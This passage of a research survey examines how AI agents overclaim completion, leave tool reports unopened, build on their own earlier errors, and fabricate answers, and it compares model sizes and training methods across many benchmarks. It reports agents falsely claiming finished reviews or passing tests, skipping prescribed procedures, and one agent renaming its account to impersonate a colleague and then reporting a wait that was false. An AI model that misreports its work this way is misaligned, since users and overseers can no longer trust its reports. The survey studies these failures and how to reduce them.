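An agent could open a file and still misreport what it contained. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly, replacing the weak condition in the file with the one the standard argument uses. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. This is the same kind of error as giving Harlow Freight a typical termination fee, because the model supplied what such a document usually contains. The researchers present this as an interpretation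 of a few reports and don't compare models on it.

### Stopping early in other tasks

Agents also stop too soon on tasks other than file review. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act as advocates for patients, with up to 150 actions per case. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and 219 because it ran out of actions. Nearly all of the agents that stopped early had done some of the work. But *BABA-Bench* attributes incomplete cases mainly to agents failing to find the route to the required outcome, so many of these agents may have been stuck.

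In 717 *BABA-Bench* runs, the agent's closing summary clearly claimed that the case was complete, and 233 of those claims (32%) were false. That 32% is a share of claims, so it isn't comparable with OverclaimBench's 52.8%, which is the share of incomplete runs that explicitly claimed a full review. The nearest equivalent in *BABA-Bench* is 233 of 1,053 incomplete runs, or about 22%, assuming that both counts use the same definition of incomplete.

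High-tier models stop early too. *CAVEAT* (2026) has agents shop for products on sites designed to steer them towards poor choices. In its hardest set, the best product is deep in 88 pages of results. In all 50 of its failures, GPT-5.6 sol stopped on the first page and bought something that met the basic requirements. Agents often stated that they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product. *CAVEAT* treats this as poor judgment about when to stop, but a shopper also can't tell from such a statement that the agent skipped 87 pages.

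In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined a related problem in search agents, which they call illusory completion. An agent has to find an answer that meets several conditions, such as a haulier with 60 days' notice, no termination fee and a depot in Rotterdam, but treats the task as solved while at least one condition is unchecked or unmet.

After each step, a separate model records two things for every candidate and condition: whether the search results support it, and whether the agent behaves as if it holds. Comparing the two records reveals four kinds of failure:

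- The agent asserts that the haulier has a depot in Rotterdam without any evidence.
- It finds a page showing that the depot has closed, and overlooks it.
- It repeats similar searches that turn up nothing new, then gives up and answers.
- It answers without ever considering the depot.

An answer can be correct and still fail this test, just as a model can give Harlow's fee correctly from habit. Ko and colleagues then showed agents a running list of the conditions they had verified. This cut the number of insufficiently checked answers by up to 26.5% and raised accuracy by up to 11.6%. At least some of the agents' false confidence therefore came from losing track of what they had checked, which is easier to fix than a tendency to mislead.

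### Tool reports that agents never open

Many agent programs save a long tool result to a file instead of putting it all in the context, and leave the agent to open it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle this, using chemistry questions that require a simulator. GPT-5.1 left the simulator's report unopened in 53.0% of runs, GPT-5.2 in 60.3%, GPT-5.4 in 41.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10.5%.

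The GPT models mostly weren't inventing their answers, though. They usually took them from a second file, where the simulator can write values the agent asks for. This file normally held the same value as the report but with more digits, which caused a different error. In one case the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, truncated the number instead of rounding it, and chose the wrong option, 2.750.

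When the researchers held the simulation fixed and changed only how the agent received the report, GPT-5.2 was 9.4 percentage points less accurate if it had to open the report itself. Telling the agents to round properly didn't help, but telling them that the report was the authoritative source cut the share of unopened reports to below 2% and largely eliminated the truncation error.

Counting every unopened report as a fabrication would therefore greatly overstate the problem here. The three GPT models are successive versions rather than different sizes, and even the newest skipped the report in about two out of five runs. Zhang and colleagues didn't have full logs for the higher-tier Claude Opus 4.6, so their results don't show whether a higher tier opens more reports.

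Agents may also ignore an instruction about how to read. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) introduced BS-Bench, which tests whether agents follow a prescribed procedure, such as opening 50 files one at a time instead of processing them in a batch with a tool. Under the mildest wording of the instruction, none of six models complied in any of 60 sessions, even though Claude Sonnet 4 had agreed to the procedure every time. Because every model scored zero, this result can't show whether size affects compliance.

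Firmer wording produced differences that did not favour large models. GPT-4o mini complied in every session, whether the prompt forbade batch reading, invoked a senior auditor or mentioned a deadline. The higher-tier GPT-4o averaged 0%, 62% and 48% compliance respectively. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, complied far more often than Llama 3.3 70B.

These results show whether agents followed a method more than whether they read the files, because a batch call may still process every file. They also come from a single author, older models and only about ten sessions per wording. But Shin's test supports checking logs, because nine people who saw only the agents' written replies failed, by majority vote, to identify any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the procedure.

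### False success from the strongest model

A more capable model can also produce more convincing false claims. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a system meant to prevent an agent from declaring success without proof. A model first turns the goal into a series of steps, each with a test that a computer can run. The agent can report "done" only after every test on the path has run and passed. Otherwise it must stop and say that it did not finish.

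Deng shows that this rules out false success if the tests never pass wrongly, the software enforces them, and together they cover the whole goal. The last assumption is the weak point, because a model writes the plan. If the goal is to reject four kinds of unsafe file path and the plan tests for only one, the agent can pass every test without meeting the goal.

In the main experiment, three models worked on 70 programming tasks under Autopilot and two other systems, with five attempts at each. A claim of success counted as a fabrication if a hidden test contradicted it.

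| Model | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model | 2.86% | 22.29% | 64.57% |
| Mid-tier, tuned for code | 0.00% | 1.14% | 4.00% |
| Mid-tier, tuned for reasoning | 0.00% | 0.86% | 6.57% |

All ten of Autopilot's remaining fabrications came from the strongest model, and that model also fabricated far more under the other two systems. Deng's explanation is that the weaker models couldn't write code plausible enough to pass the checks. This can only be part of the reason, because in 93.3% of the runs that Autopilot stopped, a check had rejected the plan before the agent wrote any code.

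The rates in the table also depend on how often a model claims success, because a model that never reaches the end of a task can't falsely report finishing it. Across the three models combined, about 47% of success claims under StateFlow were false, compared with roughly 11% under Autopilot. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the drop in fabrications from 25.05% of runs to 0.95%. Autopilot fabricated in fewer runs partly because it rarely claimed success, and it solved none of the tasks taken from real software projects.

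The link between strength and fabrication is also uncertain. In Deng's earlier development runs, the only three fabrications came from the weakest model, which had miscopied a filename or dropped requirements when writing its plan. Deng then added the check on plans and left that model out of the main experiment. The labels describe capability rather than parameter count, the models had different specializations, and Deng is an independent researcher working alone. The result suggests that more capable models can make more false claims of success, but it can't establish how often.

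### Real coding sessions and developers' own checks

Developers have begun to measure this behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards, or safety reports, published with its Claude 5 models. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Smyth and colleagues quote no rates by tier from any of these cards, so the examples show that developers know about the problem, but not whether higher tiers have less of it.

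In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 ordinary coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, looking for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Smyth and colleagues cite the study as finding that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of these episodes.

Over time, such episodes became less common overall, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents misreport their work more often. If episodes fell from 20 to 10 per 100 sessions while the share involving false reports rose from 15% to 25%, false reports would fall from 3 to 2.5 per 100 sessions. The change could also reflect newer models, better software or developers who check more carefully. Because Tang and colleagues relied on developers' objections, a false claim to have read every file would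 count only if somebody noticed it.

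## In long runs, do larger models stop building on their own mistakes?

Larger models usually get further before their first mistake, but once the context contains mistakes, size alone does not reliably prevent more. Reasoning before each answer helps a lot on some tasks and much less on others.

In a long run, much of the context can be the model's own earlier output. Suppose an agent working through the 200 contracts guesses early on that Harlow Freight charges a €12,000 termination fee, and records the figure in its notes. Much later, it compares the hauliers' fees using its notes instead of the contracts. Nothing in the notes marks the figure as a guess, so it looks as if it came from the contract. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) calls this "history error accumulation" and warns that the resulting work can be internally consistent but wrong.

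Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a model building on its own mistakes while playing Pokémon. In a remake of the game, the player must bring tea to a thirsty guard. The original game has no such item, but the model playing it became fixated on the tea. In worse cases, false information spread through the model's goals and its summary of the game, and often took a very long time to undo.

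### How small error rates add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, so 37% of 100-step runs are free of error. At 99.9%, about 90% are. The same formula gives the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s of making no error:

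H = ln(s)/ln(p)

H, the task length at which a model has an even chance of success, is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore makes H about ten times as long.

This arithmetic understates the problem if errors lead to more errors. Suppose a model's accuracy is 99% until its first mistake and 95% afterwards. It still completes 37% of its runs without error, because those runs never reach the lower accuracy. But its average number of errors per run rises from 1.0 to

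0.63 + 0.05 × 36.6 = 2.5

where 0.63 is the chance of making a first error and 36.6 is the average number of steps left after it, counting error-free runs as zero. The table adds an invented larger model that makes its first mistake less often but is just as unreliable afterwards.

| Invented model | Error-free runs of 100 steps | Errors per run | Errors per run that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
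| 99% accurate throughout | 37% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 99%, then 95% after an error | 37% | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 99.9%, then 95% after an error | 90% | 0.3 | 3.5 |

The larger model goes wrong far less often, but its bad runs are nearly as bad as the smaller model's.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. An agent that reopens the Harlow contract can still remove the €12,000. Some models are also accurate enough to complete long runs. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents its test of 196 tool calls, each depending on earlier results, as evidence against this pessimism. A model needs about 99.65% accuracy per step to have even a 50% chance of completing that many steps without error.

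### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can keep carrying out a plan when they don't have to devise it or know any facts. The prompt gives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and replies with the new running total. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −32, the correct reply is 25.

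The researchers tested two model families, Qwen3 (4B, 8B, 14B and 32B) and Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B), and told the models to answer without reasoning. All but the two 4B models were almost perfect on the first turn. Qwen3 32B did best over longer runs, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the share would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

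Larger models lasted longer in both families, and the benefit showed no sign of levelling off. Sinha and colleagues didn't fit a curve because they had at most four sizes per family. The prompt supplies everything the task needs, so the usual explanation for large models' advantage, that they know more, can't apply here.

### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. The growing length of the context or the mistakes in it could explain this. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so starting from a wrong total didn't count as a new mistake.

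When the history contained no errors, larger models were more accurate at turn 100. Three very large ones, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect, so at that size length alone caused little loss of accuracy, at least over 100 turns of simple addition. (Long supplied documents are a harder test, as Roig's results showed.) But even these three models became less accurate as the share of planted errors increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

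The paper's abstract says that scaling alone does not reduce self-conditioning, but the caption to its main chart says that scaling increases it. The abstract's claim is safer, because a steeper decline in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more susceptible to self-conditioning. A model that is nearly perfect with a clean history has more accuracy to lose than one that already makes mistakes.

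Size might still not help, because models learn from examples in their context. Showing a model a few correct answers often improves its next one, but a history full of wrong totals is also a set of examples, and larger models tend to be better at continuing whatever pattern they find. The same ability that helps a large model follow good notes may therefore also make it prone to repeating earlier errors.

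The simplest remedy, deleting old turns, let the models last longer. But it works here only because the latest total is all the model needs from its earlier replies. An agent comparing 200 contracts, for example, can't discard its notes on the first 150.

### What reasoning changes

With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models no longer self-conditioned. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every answer in the history was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had so little effect. Sinha and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a task correctly, may have weakened its tendency to continue a pattern.

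Gemma 3, an ordinary model, still self-conditioned when asked to think step by step. Even with reasoning, larger Qwen3 models lasted more turns than smaller ones when each turn required adding ten numbers. Comparisons between sizes therefore need to hold reasoning constant.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models remain vulnerable when they have to engage with a mistake. They gave 11 models problems in maths, science, coding and other areas, each with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check each solution before writing their own. The table averages the paper's results with one wrong solution over eight sets of problems, weighted equally.

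| Model | Accuracy with no draft | Accuracy with one wrong draft | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.0% | 24.2% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.9% | 50.4% | 25% |
| Nemotron 7B | 59.3% | 42.0% | 29% |
| Nemotron 32B | 74.4% | 54.9% | 26% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.3% | 29.4% | 44% |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.4% | 39.7% | 35% |

In all three pairs, the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy. In percentage points, only gpt-oss shows a large benefit from size. Nemotron 32B lost slightly more points than the 7B (19.5 compared with 17.4), and the two Qwen3 models lost almost the same number. Cheng and colleagues conclude that scale does not substantially reduce the problem, which is fair for Nemotron and Qwen3 but understates the difference for gpt-oss.

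The strongest commercial models lost much less. Given one wrong draft, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points on any of four maths competitions, and Gemini 3 Pro at most about 4. Their sizes are undisclosed, though, and the researchers didn't give them the other kinds of problem.

Telling models that the draft was wrong often failed to restore the lost accuracy. Most still did worse than with no draft, and on a number puzzle their new attempts still resembled the rejected one. This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues' results, but the tasks differ. Qwen3 could ignore its old totals, while Cheng and colleagues' prompt directed the model's attention to the bad solution. An agent revising its own report is probably closer to Cheng and colleagues' task. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell with each round.

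### Newer tests of the same effect

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested Qwen3 8B again, without reasoning, on a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, the model processed a record and wrote down the total processed so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one count in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder with the correct count preceded each later message, the model recovered within two steps in all 20 runs.

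Serval's test measures whether an old error persists, while Sinha and colleagues' test measures whether it causes new ones. In Serval's runs, the model kept adding 1 correctly, but to a wrong total. The €12,000 fee could persist in the same way, with every later calculation done correctly from a wrong starting figure.

The results on size are mixed. Qwen3 14B and 32B were better than the 8B at recognizing records they had already seen. Yet in ten preliminary runs per size, the median first failure came at step 173 for the 14B and at about step 100 for the 32B. Serval warns that most first failures are isolated one-letter slips, so the 32B's earlier failures are weak evidence that it was less reliable. The main experiments used only the 8B. The author works alone at a company laboratory.

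More recent commercial models also repeat old mistakes. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the conversation, either as the model's earlier replies or as the user's suggestions. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% on spatial maths problems and 40% on coding. Among small open models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Training on histories with deliberate mistakes improved performance in such conversations by 43% to 60% compared with the same training without the mistakes, so training can reduce the weakness without changing the model's size.

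Neither study repeats the planted-error test on models of different sizes from a newer family. The evidence that size alone doesn't eliminate self-conditioning still comes mainly from models released in 2025.

### False references in conversation

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested whether invented references carry over from one answer to the next. They wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and used a sample of those from the first three areas. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions after each one.

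Outside coding, the tested model had to cite a source for each factual claim. A judging model then looked up the source and counted the claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist as cited or didn't support it. For coding, the judging model flagged any response that used a non-existent package or function. The table gives average rates without web search.

| Developer's range | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
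|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, mini, standard | 85.1% | 75.9% | 71.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 79.5% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Pro | 69.5% | – | 61.9% |

Higher tiers did better in every range, but the gain depended heavily on the subject. Between Haiku and Opus, the rate fell from 62.5% to 25.7% in coding, but only from 95.7% to 85.6% on medical guidelines. These rates are also weak evidence about reading, since without web search the models had to cite sources from memory.

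Web search cut Opus's average rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. It was much better at preventing false references than false descriptions of real ones. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still didn't support 51.6% of its claims. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open many papers because they were PDFs, so a model may have found the right paper and then invented its contents.

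Hallucinations became more common over the three turns, except in coding, where the follow-up questions tended to be narrower. On research questions, between 3.7% and 20.5% of the false references in a model's first answer reappeared later. GPT-5.2 gave fewer false references in its first answers than GPT-5 (166 versus 299) but repeated more of them (34 versus 16). The researchers counted these repeats only for high-tier and large open models, so the results can't show whether small models repeat false references more often.

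Fan and colleagues interpret the rise as self-conditioning, which is plausible. But a follow-up about the same paper would also lead a model to cite it again, and later questions may have been harder. A planted-error test would help settle this. Three turns is also short compared with the 100 in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, or the hundreds of steps an agent may take.

### Early errors in agents' logs

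Logs of longer tasks show early errors causing later failures. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests extended data analysis, problems specific to long tasks made up 52% to 69% of each model's failures, with GPT-5.4 at the low end. The most common such problem was a step that was correct in itself but relied on a wrong earlier result.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced 95 failed runs back to their first serious error, which typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

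Wang and colleagues didn't compare model sizes, and they used a Claude model to do the annotation. Because they studied only failures, their figures don't show how often agents catch an early mistake and recover. In 26 of 58 failed runs from one collection, a content filter stopped the main agent, and the surrounding software issued a false final answer that no agent had written.

Checking early seems to work better than checking the finished report. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), invented facts passed through four models in turn, becoming part of an analysis and eventually an edited conclusion. GPT-4o's ability to detect them fell by 21.1 percentage points between the first stage and the last. Running the same checks between stages instead of only at the end reduced the share of invented facts that survived by 42.2 points. For the Harlow contract, that would mean checking the €12,000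 against clause 14 before the agent writes the figure in its notes.

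## Is the difference due to size or to training?

Both size and training matter. Changes in training can alter a model's fabrication rate as much as a large increase in size, though not always for the better. In Roig's 2026 study, an update to Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reduced fabrication slightly more than moving to the original 8B model did. Two updates to Z.ai's GLM 4.5 increased fabrication at 32K tokens, although the model stayed about the same size.

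### What else changes with size

Even models from the same family rarely differ only in parameter count. A developer may train its larger model on more text, which would make size look more useful than it is. Meta did the opposite with Llama 4, training Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and the larger Maverick on about 22 trillion. Maverick still fabricated less, so extra training data can't explain the difference.

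Post-training can also differ within a family. Alibaba put Qwen3 32B through a four-stage process, but trained the 14B and smaller models mainly to imitate larger ones, a method called distillation. Qwen3's fabrication rate stopped falling between 14B and 32B, where the training method also changed. Size may stop helping at that point, or distillation from a larger model may have lowered the 14B's rate.

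Developers usually teach a model to handle long inputs in a separate stage of training on long documents. If the larger model in a family gets more of this training, size will seem to help more as documents get longer, even if it isn't the cause. Giving the smaller model more of this training can hide a benefit of size.

Comparing a large model that reasons with a small one that doesn't can also exaggerate the effect of size, because reasoning itself can reduce errors. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, reasoning stopped Qwen3 from building on its own mistakes. But according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its chat model on HalluHard, the test of false references. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers, with more claims to get wrong.

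To save memory, companies often store each parameter of a large model in 8 bits instead of 16. This lower precision could hide some of the large model's advantage over a small one running at full precision. In Roig's study, the 8-bit version of Qwen3 235B fabricated on 23.31% of unanswerable questions at 32K, compared with 19.84% for the standard version. The two versions were within half a point of each other at 128K and 200K, so the difference at 32K may be noise.

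The software that runs a model can matter more than numerical precision. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated on 6.35% of questions on one make of chip and 14.38% on another, and Roig suspects that an older version of the software caused the higher rate. With agents, the surrounding program can also differ between models. Claude Code, for example, reportedly gives an instruction about subagents only to Opus 5. A program that listed every unopened file before the agent wrote its report might make a small model look as thorough as a large one.

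### Same size, different release

Comparing two releases of the same size removes the effect of parameter count. The table lists Roig's best-case fabrication rates at 32K tokens, with the oldest release first, and the approximate d′ (how well a model distinguishes present facts from absent ones), calculated as before.

| Releases of the same or nearly the same size | Fabrication rate | Approximate d′ |
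|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, V3.1 (671B, 37B active) | 26.49%, 6.35% | 1.74, 3.44 |
| Qwen3 4B, 4B 2507 | 57.44%, 25.30% | 0.66, 1.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 3.3 70B | 49.50%, 41.67% | 1.20, 1.07 |
| MiniMax M2, M2.1 (230B, 10B active) | 6.55%, 5.06% | 3.33, 3.72 |
| GLM 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 (about 355B, 32B active) | 1.19%, 7.04%, 16.27% | 4.08, 3.03, 2.61 |

DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated about a quarter as often as V3 and found more of the facts in the documents (97.22% compared with 88.19%). The improvement held at 128K, where V3 fabricated on 30.49% of questions and V3.1 on 7.36%. DeepSeek gave V3.1 both about 840 billion tokens of additional long-context training and new post-training, so we can't tell which helped more.

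The updated Qwen3 4B (version 2507) fabricated slightly less than the original 8B, which had a rate of 27.48%. Some of this could be because the 2507 version in Roig's test only answers directly, while the original 4B can also reason before answering.

Llama 3.3's lower fabrication rate is less impressive because its grounding accuracy at 32K also fell, from 89.95% to 80.46%, and its d′ is no higher than Llama 3.1's. It seems to decline to answer more often without being better at detecting when a fact is missing. At 128K, its fabrication rate was less than 3 percentage points below Llama 3.1's.

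GLM fabricated more often with each release. At 32K, GLM 4.7 fabricated almost 14 times as often as GLM 4.5. Z.ai promoted the later releases largely for coding and agent work, and training for that work may have made them too ready to answer, but Roig's results can't establish the cause.

The effects of size cover a similar range to those of updates. From the smallest to the largest model that Roig tested in each family, the fabrication rate fell by 36 points for the original Qwen3 dense models, 28 for Qwen3 Coder, 16 for Llama 4, 13 for Llama 3.1, 4 for Qwen 2.5 and 2 for GLM 4.5. The biggest improvement from an update was 32 points, for Qwen3 4B, which is close to the biggest from size.

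But in each of these families the largest model fabricated less than the smallest, whereas both GLM updates fabricated more than the versions they replaced. On this evidence, choosing the largest model in a family is safer than choosing the newest release, although fabrication can still increase from one size to the next, as it did from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B.

The DeepSeek and Qwen3 updates do support Roig's view that resistance to fabrication is largely a product of training.

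### Why people thought larger models were less truthful

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. For example, a model asked what happens if you smash a mirror might repeat the superstition that you will have seven years' bad luck. Larger models generally did worse. In the GPT-Neo family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a much smaller one. The researchers attributed this to larger models being better at imitating human text, including its mistakes.

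The test was also designed to be hard for large models. The researchers tried many of their draft questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it answered correctly. They counted a reply as truthful if it said nothing false, so a small model could score well with uninformative answers, just as a model that reads poorly can have a low fabrication rate.

Post-training soon weakened the link between model size and false answers. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before post-training, but much better afterwards. Scores from newer models are harder to interpret, because the questions may have been in some models' training data.

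Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) revived the concern in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. They tested models from the GPT, Llama and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and transforming short pieces of information. They classified each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

Larger models with more post-training answered more questions correctly but avoided fewer, so wrong answers made up a growing share of the questions they didn't get right. This fits with developers rewarding models for guessing. It is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the newest GPT models differed from the oldest in both size and post-training. The avoidant category included evasive and irrelevant replies, so a small model that wrote nonsense could appear more cautious than a large one that gave a wrong answer.

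Neither study tested long documents. TruthfulQA gives the model no text to read, and Zhou and colleagues used only short prompts. Repeating a superstition is also a different mistake from inventing a termination fee for Harlow Freight, because the superstition appears often in training text and the fee appears nowhere.

### Knowing more and admitting ignorance

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that separates what models know from how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks factual questions without supplying any documents, and models can decline to answer. It defines the hallucination rate as

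wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out questions that the model got right, so it shows how a model behaves when it doesn't have the full answer.

The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in late 2025, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lower-tier Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly, but it was no more likely to decline to answer when it didn't have the correct answer. Similarly, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy when the test launched, which Artificial Analysis (2025) tentatively linked to its reported 3 trillion parameters, but its hallucination rate was 64%.

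A year later, two of Google's models had the lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. As of 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. Since 2025, Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy, but that is unlikely to explain a drop from 88%. Google doesn't publish the sizes of these models, but two tiers of Gemini 2.5 had the same rate, so new training is a more likely explanation for the drop than a larger model.

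Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, the most of any model on the list, but it guesses far more often than Carbon. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 46, so it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of the questions it fails to answer correctly that it gets wrong, which is 22 out of 32, or about 69%. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answers about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly.

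A high hallucination rate doesn't always mean many wrong answers, though. A model that got 20% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 60% would look more cautious than Fable 5.1 but get 48% of all the questions wrong. As a model learns more facts, its number of wrong answers can fall while its hallucination rate rises. Zhou and colleagues' finding about the growing share of wrong answers has the same ambiguity.

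These scores are also only indirect evidence about reading. Answering "I don't know" to a question about a historical date may draw on some of the same ability as reporting that a contract states no fee, but the second task also requires the model to search the contract.

### How quickly findings go out of date

Some older results about fabrication no longer describe current models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited claims on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a claim expired if, by the end of that period, the effect was a fifth of its original size or less. They found that 44% of the claims had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had strengthened.

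Two of the expired claims concern fabrication and long documents. Models now have much less trouble finding facts in the middle of a long context, and they rarely invent academic citations. In a 2023 study, 55% of the citations in short literature reviews by ChatGPT were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely produced fake citations. But models still invented software package names and hallucinated in specialist subjects, though less often than before.

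A claim that is no longer true of models in general can still be true of individual models. Queen and Zou also measure trends by release date, and their models vary in size, so the improvement could come from size, training or both. Finding a fact in the middle of a document tests grounding accuracy, not abstention.

The retest appeared as a blog post without peer review, and Nature reported on it. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarizes Nature's report. In it, Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, cautions that false references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, and not always the newest ones.

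### Training on small details

Liu and colleagues' work on safety regulations comes closest to separating the effects of size and training, because they gave the same additional training to models of several sizes. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

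In ordinary training pairs, the two answers differ in many ways, so it isn't clear which difference the model should learn from. Liu and colleagues used pairs whose answers differed in only one detail. The better answer might give a pressure limit of 70 megapascals and the worse one 75. In these pairs, the training signal was 3.8 times as strong at the changed words as elsewhere, compared with 1.1 times for ordinary pairs.

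| Model | Details wrong before training | Details wrong after training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 22% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 14% | 6% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 13% | 58% |

After training, the 7B made fewer errors than the untrained 72B. The trained 72B made fewer still, so size still mattered after training. The two effects roughly multiply. Without training, the 72B's error rate is 50% of the 7B's, and training reduces the 7B's rate to 39% of its original value. Combining the two predicts an error rate of 28% × 0.50 × 0.39 = 5.5% for the trained 72B, close to the 6% that Liu and colleagues measured.

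Both models made more errors on longer documents. The trained 7B's error rate rose from 8% on the shortest inputs to 15% on the longest, while the untrained model's rose from 22% to 36%. Training therefore halved the increase in percentage points, but the trained model's error rate still nearly doubled.

The training also closely matched the test, because the researchers built the training pairs around the same five kinds of error they later counted. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the task and the answer format. Training the 7B model on good answers alone cut its error rate from 28% to 19%, more than half of the total gain. On document types the training didn't cover, the full method reduced errors by about 42%, from 26% to 15% on financial documents and from 24% to 14% on medical ones.

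### Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance

Reinforcement learning can target abstention directly, by rewarding a model for declining to answer when it lacks the information. *CalibraRL* (2026) applies this approach to questions about supplied documents. The method distinguishes correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and measures confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. This measure takes little compute because it needs only one response, but a model can give high probability to the wording of an answer whose content it has invented.

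Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several such methods for a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. To teach it to work with long inputs, Reflection collected tasks of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens and sampled several answers to each from another model. It then trained on the best answer to each task, provided that answer met a minimum score. For open-ended tasks, the score covered correctness, completeness and whether the answer was based on the supplied text. This imitation training came before any reinforcement learning, and Reflection says the resulting gains on long-context tests lasted through the later stages.

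Reflection also removed examples in which a model guessed instead of admitting that it lacked a tool or current information. For its tool-use examples, a judging model checked that the reported facts came from the tools' results.

The reinforcement learning for abstention used factual questions without documents and rewarded the model for answering only when it knew the answer. Reflection first had to train the model on examples that included abstentions, because it rarely abstained by itself and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs. About two-thirds of the examples were abstentions and the rest were correct answers.

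Reflection gives an approximate formula for how quickly reinforcement learning changes a behaviour. If a share π of responses has the behaviour, then

dL/dt ≈ 2kgπ(1 − π)

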